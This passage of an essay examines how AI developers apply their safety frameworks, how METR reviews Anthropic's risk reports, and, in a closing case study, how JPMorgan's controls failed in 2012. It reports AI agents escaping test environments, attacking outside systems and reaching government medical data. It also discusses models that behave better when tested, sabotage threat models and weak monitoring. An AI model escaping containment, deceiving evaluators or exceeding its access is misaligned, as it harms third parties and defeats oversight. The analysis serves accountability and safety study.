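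OpenAI's reading of its rule may have been sincere, and the rule may simply have been badly worded. But the company handled uncertainty differently with Astra in August, when it applied the stricter rule because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. It released GPT-5.3-Codex without treating the extra safeguards as required, even though it couldn't robustly measure one of the model's abilities.

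Google had defended its updated Deep Think mode by citing the older model's evaluations and then some additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this to mean that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model, so people spent a week using an unannounced frontier model while Google cited the evaluation of an older one. If so, Google was wrong to rely on the older model's evaluations, though it may still have run the additional ones. Without seeing those, outsiders can't check whether Google broke its rule on testing or only delayed publishing the results.

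xAI's case leaves less room for interpretation. Its August 2025 framework limited dishonesty on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else. A model that lied more than half the time was not supposed to be deployed. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI's own model card gave the number.

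xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding and not for general conversation. There is something to this, since MASK doesn't test whether a model writes honest code. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with agents, which act on their own, than with chatbots. A coding agent that falsely reports that its program passed every test can do real damage. And if xAI thought the limit should cover only some models, it could have written this into the framework the week before.

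xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. On a test with a thousand questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three points either way, so the result can't establish that the model's true rate was below the limit. xAI could have trained it until it just passed, which would have been a genuine if small success for the rule. It could also have run the test several times and reported a good result.

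None of these four releases is known to have been delayed. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, which was embarrassing and took days. In the other three cases, the company kept its model on sale and argued about what the rule meant.

### Telling the people affected

When a model attacks someone else's computers during a test, the victim needs to know quickly. OpenAI has a worse record on notifying victims quickly than on delaying releases.

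The Hugging Face attack became public in July, the month it happened, and OpenAI later cited it openly to explain its pauses. Fifteen state attorneys general still ordered the company to preserve its evidence, including any notes that its agents had left for future versions of themselves, according to The Next Web. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that AI agents had escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents. There had already been hints that the July attack wasn't an isolated case. In a second-hand account quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Dan Shipper, the head of the software and media company Every, said in August that OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem was apparently more widespread and had gone on longer than they first thought.

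In a more troubling case, OpenAI's agents gained access to medical data held by the Australian government, and Jackson writes that the company seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks. A short warning would have let the Australians start checking their own systems while OpenAI took the time it needed to report accurately what its agents had done. The warning would have embarrassed OpenAI and perhaps led to a lawsuit, but unlike a delayed launch, it would not have lost the company any sales.

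OpenAI has since described how it decides what to disclose. Employees can flag a safety incident for possible publication, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, EconoTimes reports. The group is made up of OpenAI's own leaders. The procedure gives worried employees a way to raise concerns, but nobody in it represents the people whose data the agents reached.

Anthropic searched its own models' transcripts for incidents like OpenAI's, and Axios lists both Anthropic and Meta among the companies that have reported similar escapes during internal testing. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking, because a developer that never looked could truthfully say it knew of no such cases. But Anthropic chose which transcripts to search and what counted as an incident, so its count is hard to compare with other developers' counts.

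OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier for the others to come forward. In Dye's model of sellers who hide bad results, silence works because buyers think the seller may never have tested. After July, everyone knew that frontier models could break out of their test environments and that developers had transcripts to search, so a silent company was more likely to seem to be hiding something.

### What the record can prove

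The known cases show that developers sometimes act on danger signals, but not how often. A company that had four alarms and acted on all of them in public would look the same to outsiders as one that had twenty, acted on four in public and buried the other sixteen. Developers may also have held back models without outsiders knowing. OpenAI's November statement refers to holding back "models", in the plural, but EconoTimes names only GPT-6.1 Astra.

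These lapses are also known largely because the companies published the evidence. xAI published the 71.9% figure, OpenAI described its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, and the passage on page 29 was in OpenAI's own report. A developer that published less would have fewer known lapses, so ranking companies by the number of lapses critics have found would be a mistake.

A developer that announces a model is too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is powerful. OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking responsible when it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Four weeks after warning that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, OpenAI released it, and the company's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Jackson expected people to dismiss the shelving as a stunt but doubted that it was one, partly because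 investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Axios reported that some of Anthropic's investors had also wanted its chief executive to tone down his warnings.

A company's motives can be mixed, but what it gave up is better evidence of sincerity than what it said. The monitoring uses OpenAI's computing power every day, whether or not anyone writes about it, and publicity can't make up the time lost when a training run is paused. These sacrifices aren't evidence of pure altruism, because a model that escapes from a test can also damage OpenAI's own systems.

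The sacrifices have also been small relative to the size of the companies. If shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI a tenth of its sales for seven weeks, it lost roughly $540 million, based on third-quarter sales of $10 billion. That is probably more than most companies would give up over results that nobody outside had seen, but it is less than 0.05% of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was seeking investment in November.

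In all four cases of restraint, the developer had a remedy that it could put in place within weeks or months, and it expected to sell the model or a successor afterwards. A company that accepts such a delay might still refuse to abandon a model it couldn't fix, or to stay behind its rivals for a year. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's leaders faced the harder choice in advance and changed their policy before any test result could force a long pause.

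## Do the developers' judgements hold up when outsiders check them?

In five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it was much less convinced by Anthropic's arguments. In the last review, it judged that models from July might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had publicly said it hadn't reached.

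Most of the published evidence concerns Anthropic, because it writes regular risk reports and lets METR criticise them. A developer that invites outside criticism probably isn't typical, so these reviews may make the industry look better than it is.

### Right answer, thin argument

The first review covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that these models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They examined nine ways this could happen, from planting hidden flaws in code to sabotaging decisions inside governments. They based their judgement on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted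 from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the other two. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests might miss a model that acted on a bad goal without writing down any reasoning. METR thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4 and agreed that the risk was low.

The review also improved the report. METR had raised 23 issues with earlier drafts, six of them significant. It raised 12 with the published version, three of them significant, and some of these were new. METR saw the unredacted text and an internal critique by Anthropic staff, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. It published a checklist of the assumptions it wanted Anthropic to confirm, but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers. METR acknowledged at the time that its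 practices wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which reached much the same conclusion about a stronger model. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It had most doubts about the alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to catch a model behaving badly. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and METR already knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

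The May review covered a different danger, that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development in some field. Anthropic again put the risk of catastrophe at very low. METR agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Part of that evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options. METR's own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

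A small survey can miss a minority view. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could do a colleague's job, and all 20 say it couldn't. Even if 14% of the whole staff thought it could, a random group of 20 would give that unanimous answer about one time in twenty. Miscounting one answer hardly changes this uncertainty. The slip favoured the conclusion Anthropic was arguing for, which is consistent with the experiments on auditors, but a single error can't establish bias.

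METR also criticized Anthropic's argument in May for leaving out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. This criticism became important later.

Both spring reviews relied partly on what had happened since Opus 4.6 went on sale. In March METR wrote that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed with no major incident. In May it cited its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic had no evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. Its decision may still have been right, but the reviewers confirmed it partly with evidence that appeared only after the release. Reviewers won't have that kind of evidence for a model that the public never uses.

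### Anthropic raises its own estimate

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's report also covered an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company didn't plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

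The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the decision to raise the estimate divided senior people at Anthropic. Anthropic had a Claude model review the assessment, and the disagreement became public when the company published that review. The review took 24 minutes. It began by disclosing the conflict of interest, and called the assessment candid and largely faithful. It also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

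In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

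An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited no longer holds when the next model is more capable. Safety assessments have relied heavily on this argument since the first review, when Anthropic's first claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks.

Even with more effort, Anthropic may not have been able to write a much better report. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. Cotra, who works at METR, worries that talk of "auditing" developers is premature because companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

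### The research threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds does come close to a claim of that kind. The company's policy treats a model as highly capable once AI has doubled the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) breaks the current wording into two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in their fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speedup must be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

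Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

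The public statement accurately reflected Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for the stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This wording may be overly cautious, because investors can sue companies that sell shares for leaving out a serious risk. Later that week, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. The public learned this 16 weeks after 15 July. At double speed, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those weeks as it previously made in more than seven months.

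On the same day, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and hiring. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Brinsa adds that the team wasn't unanimous.

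The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gain, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

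METR's estimate also rests on benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, and adding the latest of these scores raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The internal scores make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Someone who looked only at public models could argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

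Cotra, who had no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. This is a fair reading, but it depends on how much of the increase in pace AI has to explain. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the extra 1, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8. Cotra's conditions require only an overall doubling that is plausibly due to AI. If AI's own contribution had to double the pace, METR's central figures would fall just short.

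The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, but METR compared the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If Anthropic's best earlier pace was 20% above the average for that period, it would need to reach 2.4 times the average to count as doubling. However, the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and a company that thinks it may be about to reach the threshold is close to expecting it.

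Cotra also worked out how much more productive researchers must be if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress. In Anthropic's example, that means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only triples, as it normally would, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' normal progress in one. Algorithmic research takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to become nine times as productive (3 × 3). Cotra allows for a range of about four to nine, then settles on roughly ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

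In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The two figures are surprisingly consistent, but the staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat channel, and Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Anthropic has accepted most of METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of them matched his own conclusions, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. His opinion matters because he decides what the policy's wording means. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told the chair of a House of Commons committee in a letter that the company broadly agreed with METR. White accepts that the rate has roughly doubled and that AI probably caused most of the increase, but doesn't mention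 the threshold.

If Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold, its policy wouldn't require it to stop. It would need an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on a highly capable model. Its two conditional promises to delay such a model would also become relevant, but neither would be likely to cause a delay. One depends on Anthropic having a clear lead, which it could hardly show now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. The other depends on every competitor making a strong case that it has contained the risk, and METR's October review suggests that nobody is in a good position to make one.

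The policy therefore gives Anthropic little reason to deny having crossed the threshold, so the pressure that Karnofsky described under the old policy should mostly have gone. The stock market listing could have created a different pressure in November, but its direction isn't obvious. Some investors would worry about new regulation, and others would welcome the news that the company's research had doubled in speed.

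### What METR could see and publish

METR could examine only what Anthropic agreed to show it. For the November study, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data from training and time with the researchers who understood them. Brinsa reports that this was more than METR expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and did not receive access to them.

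METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative for their conclusions about risk. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

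In October 2025, METR found that Anthropic's redactions to its own report were small and reasonable. They covered such things as how the company filtered its training data. A year later, Anthropic was redacting the reviewers' evidence on the study's central question.

Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. This may well be true, and publishing ways to speed up AI research would harm safety as well as Anthropic's lead. But both concerns would justify the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each one counted. The committee had asked about the redactions, and White refused to give it the full report or the missing information. The letter acknowledges that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting to get the study at all.

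Anthropic's power over publication has differed from one review to the next. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal risk report alone, on terms that let Anthropic redact or veto their October review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that they saw METR's real opinion, though Anthropic might have been more tempted to use these powers on a harsher review.

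Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

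The November study had begun in August, and Anthropic's right to redact it was much broader. The new categories will help the public only if they are applied narrowly. The phrase "information about the design of its models", if read broadly, could cover much of what Anthropic removed in November.

Outside evaluators need skill as well as access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

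### Who paid

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but the company supplied free tokens, the units developers use to measure how much their models are used. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used them mostly to analyse data. This arrangement is usual for METR, which lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon alongside Anthropic as companies that have given it access and tokens.

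An evaluator that takes no fees can still depend on the company it evaluates. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR is too small for the job, isn't meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The piece quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. By comparison, an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

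Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can publish an unwelcome finding, but it can't stop a release, and it would lose access to most of its information if Anthropic ended the arrangement. Its independence is harder to judge. Moore and colleagues found that even advisers on a flat fee favoured their own side, so friendship and a shared office could plausibly influence reviewers who take no money. But METR has published several findings that embarrassed Anthropic. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all five times, which is consistent with Anthropic being right, but also with reviewers being reluctant to say that a friendly company was endangering the world.

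Money plays a larger part in Anthropic's other big evaluation partnership. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the success of the technology it will evaluate. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A month later it wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

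### A government test of GPT-6 Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't need developers' money. It also runs its own tests, whereas METR's five reviews mostly examined Anthropic's arguments and data. In September the Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

A customer who read only OpenAI's own test results would have concluded that the new model was less likely to attack other people's systems, but the institute's simulations gave good reason to doubt that.

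## How did JPMorgan's risk controls fail in the London Whale losses of 2012?

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, then the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on one portfolio. The bank had many of the safeguards that critics want AI developers to have. It set numerical risk limits, employed risk managers to watch its traders, and required a specialist group to approve any new way of measuring risk. About 65 government examiners were also assigned to the bank. There were warnings from January onwards, but the traders kept adding to their positions until late March.

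JPMorgan also stood to bear nearly all of the loss itself, so the explanation from the release example, that most of the harm fell on other people, doesn't apply here. The bank's shareholders would have wanted it to act on the alarms, but the people who received those alarms had their own reasons not to.

Most of what the public knows comes from two inquiries. A task force of JPMorgan's own managers published its report in January 2013. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed in March with *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which drew on internal emails and recorded phone calls.

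### What value at risk measures

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on a given share of days, such as 95%. Suppose a bank calculates what its current holdings would have gained or lost on each of the last 100 trading days, and the six largest losses are $30 million, $18 million, $14 million, $12 million, $11 million and $9 million. The loss is $9 million or less on 95 of the 100 days, so the 95% VaR is $9 million.

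A single figure like this is easy to compare with a limit, but it doesn't show how bad the worst days could be. If the $30 million loss had been $300 million, the VaR would still be $9 million. The calculation also relies on past prices, which are a poor guide for a trader whose holdings are too large to sell without moving the market.

### The portfolio and why it grew

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion, mostly deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. From 2007 it also ran a synthetic credit portfolio of derivatives that work like insurance on companies' debts. Buyers of this protection gain when the companies look more likely to default, and sellers gain when the companies look healthier. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge that would pay out in a credit crisis, when the bank's loans and bonds were losing value.

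The net amount of debt covered by the portfolio's contracts grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. Late that year the portfolio made about $400 million from a bet on corporate defaults. In December the bank's leaders told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a measure that helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. The obvious way to do this was to close positions, but the traders expected that to be expensive, so they decided to keep the protection they had bought and offset it by selling a great deal of protection on other companies.

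Selling protection also brought in premiums, which helped to pay for the protection the traders kept. But the protection they sold didn't offset the protection they held, because the two covered different companies over different periods. When the gap between their prices moved against the traders, they sold more protection. By the end of March the portfolio had reached $157 billion, and it would now lose money in a credit crisis, along with the bank's loans.

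On 30 January, Bruno Iksil, the trader who managed the positions, warned his boss, Javier Martin-Artajo, that the size of the positions was becoming "scary". He suggested that they stop adding to them and take the losses. If Martin-Artajo had agreed, the bank would have lost a small fraction of what it eventually did. But he would have had to explain an immediate loss to his superiors, whereas more trading might still have recovered the losses.

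### January: a new model

In mid-January the portfolio pushed the Chief Investment Office over its VaR limit of $95 million. It also pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Notice of the breach went to the bank's most senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. He and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million.

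JPMorgan's executives had been told that a better value-at-risk (VaR) model was coming. Traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office thought the existing model exaggerated their risk, and a mathematician there had spent months on a replacement. The bank approved it before the end of January 2012. On 27 January, the office's VaR for the same portfolio was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

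Under the old model, the office would have had to cut its risk by more than a quarter to get back under its $95 million limit. The new model produced a lower estimate of the same risk, so the office could instead increase its risk by more than 40% before reaching the limit.

Hogan and Dimon had a plausible reason to accept the change, since models do need replacing and the old one might have been too cautious. But a new measure is most suspect when the people it constrains have asked for it and have just broken their limit. The bank could have run both models side by side for a few months and kept the limit tied to the higher figure. Anthropic faced a similar temptation in February, when it replaced a research threshold that it was struggling to apply.

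### The spreadsheet

The new model had problems that were apparent at the time. According to the task force, the model's designer had never built a VaR model before. The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. The bank's reviewers knew this and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did.

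One of the spreadsheets also contained an arithmetic mistake. To measure how much a rate had changed, it should have subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided the difference by the average of the two rates, but it divided by their sum.

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the difference is 10. Dividing that by the average of the two rates, 105, gives the correct change of about 9.5%. The spreadsheet divides by their sum, 210, and gives about 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the error halves every change it affects. If a position loses $10 million for each 1% change, the model records a loss of about $48 million instead of $95 million. If the error affects every position on every day in the model's history, the VaR is half what it should be.

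The task force thought the formula error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR. It couldn't say how much of the VaR's fall from $132 million to $66 million was due to the error, because it didn't know whether the error affected every instrument or when it had entered the spreadsheet. The new model also differed from the old one in ways that the designer had intended, so some of the fall might have happened without the error.

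Comparing the model with actual daily results could have revealed the problem without anyone opening the spreadsheet. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR on about one day in twenty. If daily results follow a bell curve and the model gives half the correct figure, losses will exceed it on about one day in five, or about four times in a month of 20 trading days instead of once. A correct model would produce four or more breaches in a month less than 2% of the time, so a few weeks of results would have given the reviewers good reason to look again. However, the check depends on honest daily results, and by then the traders were no longer reporting them.

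### More than 330 breaches

The bank also used measures other than VaR to control the portfolio. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the Chief Investment Office's limits and advisory levels between January and the end of April, about four per trading day. Many were breaches of the same few limits, day after day.

One risk limit capped how much the portfolio could gain or lose if the price of credit protection moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The office was at more than twice the limit in January and had exceeded it by more than 1,000% by mid-April. Its risk managers told colleagues that the measure was out of date and that they were designing a better one. They may have been right, since the measure added up positions that didn't move together, but nobody enforced the existing limit while they worked on a replacement.

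A breach of a risk limit usually led to an email and a discussion. Managers could raise the limit, grant an exception or wait. In the meantime, the traders could carry on without having to sell anything, whereas under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, work stops when there is doubt about an alarm.

The clearest warning came from the comprehensive risk measure, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in extreme conditions. Around the start of March, it put that figure at $6.3 billion for the synthetic credit portfolio. Peter Weiland, the senior market risk manager in the Chief Investment Office, wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage", because they were two or three times what he had seen before. Venkat Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model risk group, checked and found that the numbers had risen because the traders had added about $33 billion of positions since January.

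The estimate was for an extreme year, so it came this close to the final loss partly by luck. Even so, Weiland had asked the right person whether the alarm was false and had received a correct answer. He could then have taken the figure to Hogan and asked him to stop the trading. Instead, the office began looking for ways to lower the figure.

Weiland wasn't in a strong position to stop the traders. The office's risk managers had worked closely with them for years and, according to the task force, lacked the standing to challenge them. The office had no chief risk officer of its own until January, when Irvin Goldman took the job with little experience of risk management. Ina Drew, who headed the office, had much more authority than either man, and she ordered the traders to stop on 23 March, after the portfolio had tripled in size.

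### What the positions were worth

Traders have to value their positions every day, but these derivatives often had no single market price. Dealers quoted one price to buy and another to sell. The portfolio's traders had generally used the midpoint, but from late January they began choosing values nearer whichever end of the range made their losses look smaller.

Valuing the portfolio's $157 billion of contracts just 0.3% more favourably would make a loss look about $470 million smaller. Julien Grout, a junior trader who recorded the values, tracked the gap between his figures and the midpoints in a spreadsheet for several days in March. By 16 March the gap had reached $432 million. Iksil complained in a recorded call that the practice was becoming idiotic, and blamed Martin-Artajo for it.

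People outside the trading team could also see the gap. JPMorgan's investment bank held some of the same derivatives and valued them differently, so even someone who knew nothing about credit derivatives could have asked why one bank had two prices for the same contract. The firms on the other side of the trades also disputed the office's values, which determined how much collateral each side had to post. At their peak, these disputes came to $690 million.

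A separate valuation group was supposed to check the traders' prices. JPMorgan's task force found that the group was understaffed, with essentially one person responsible for the portfolio, and that he didn't check prices independently enough. Even after senior managers started paying attention, the bank's controllers concluded in May that the Chief Investment Office had followed accepted practice, because its values mostly fell between dealers' bid and ask prices. The controllers had calculated that using the midpoints of those prices would have added $512 million to the losses at the end of March.

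Accounting rules allow some judgement within that range, so no single value had to be false. It is much harder to defend values that consistently shifted towards the favourable end as losses mounted. The vague thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks create the same problem, because a developer can interpret each ambiguous result reasonably and still favour release every time.

### A tempest in a teapot

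On 5 and 6 April, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal reported that a JPMorgan trader in London, whom rival traders called the London Whale, had taken positions large enough to distort the market. On 10 April, his office first estimated its loss for the day at about $6 million. Ninety minutes later, after an argument between the traders, it raised the estimate to $400 million.

Three days later, Dimon told analysts on an earnings call that the matter was "a complete tempest in a teapot". The portfolio had already lost more than $1 billion that year. On the same call, Douglas Braunstein, the chief financial officer, said regulators could see the positions fully. The bank also reported the office's average VaR for the quarter as $67 million, without mentioning that it had changed the model.

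On 10 May Dimon announced that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the end of March. The bank had gone back to its old VaR model and revised its average VaR for the first quarter to $129 million. In July it cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million, because recorded calls and other evidence made it doubt that the traders had valued their positions in good faith. Losses continued as other managers unwound the trades.

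Dimon later admitted he had been badly wrong in April. The inquiries disagree about how much he should have known. He had relied on Drew and others, who told him the problem was manageable, and a chief executive can't recalculate the value of every trade. But by 13 April he had received figures on the size of the positions and the recent losses. He could have waited to reassure investors until someone outside Drew's office had checked those figures.

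### What the regulator saw

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of JPMorgan's national bank, also had chances to act. In 2010 its examiners found that the Chief Investment Office hadn't properly documented how it made investment decisions, and told it to fix this. Drew objected strongly to what she saw as interference. The OCC didn't check whether the office had complied.

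The OCC received the bank's regular risk reports in early 2012, including notices of the January breaches. The bank also told the agency that a new model would sharply lower the Chief Investment Office's VaR. Together, these facts gave examiners a reason to ask for the old model's figures as well, but none did. Some of the office's monthly reports then stopped arriving, and the examiners didn't notice.

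The Senate report also blames JPMorgan for gaps in the OCC's information. The bank left details of the synthetic credit portfolio out of its routine reports and didn't tell the examiners how fast it was growing. In 2011, Dimon temporarily stopped sending the OCC the investment bank's daily profit and loss figures because he thought they contained too much information. When newspapers first reported the trades in April 2012, the OCC asked questions, accepted the bank's explanation that they were a hedge, and treated the matter as closed. It learned about the large losses in May.

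A second regulator, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had noticed the office even earlier. The Federal Reserve OIG (2014), the central bank's internal watchdog, found that the New York Fed had planned examinations of the Chief Investment Office in 2008 and 2010 but carried out neither, and had not discussed the risks behind those plans with the OCC. Examiners who depend on a firm for their information need time to ask about what is missing from it, and both agencies were spending that time elsewhere.

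### Error, pressure and concealment

The error in the spreadsheet formula looks like an honest mistake, one that anyone might make when tired. Neither inquiry found evidence that the designer divided by the wrong number on purpose, and he had little reason to expect such a crude error to survive a review.

The review failed partly because of pressure. Martin-Artajo and others pushed for the new model while the office was over its limit, and the task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result. It thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws. The reviewers could have acted this way just because they accepted that a colleague with an urgent problem deserved a quick answer, without believing that they were helping to hide a risk. The auditors and agents in the experiments by Moore and colleagues showed a similar bias with much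 less at stake.

The valuations come closest to concealment, since Grout recorded the better-founded figures but reported others. Iksil's complaints suggest that he, at least, didn't believe the reported values were accurate, though a trader who sincerely expects prices to recover can persuade himself that a favourable value is accurate.

Honest error, pressure and concealment also made one another worse. The faulty model brought the portfolio back under the VaR limit, which would otherwise have forced the traders to shrink it, and the favourable valuations hid losses that would have shown that the model was wrong. Correcting the spreadsheet alone might not have prevented the losses, but it would have left the portfolio in breach of the VaR limit in February, when the positions were much smaller.

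### Two accounts of the same losses

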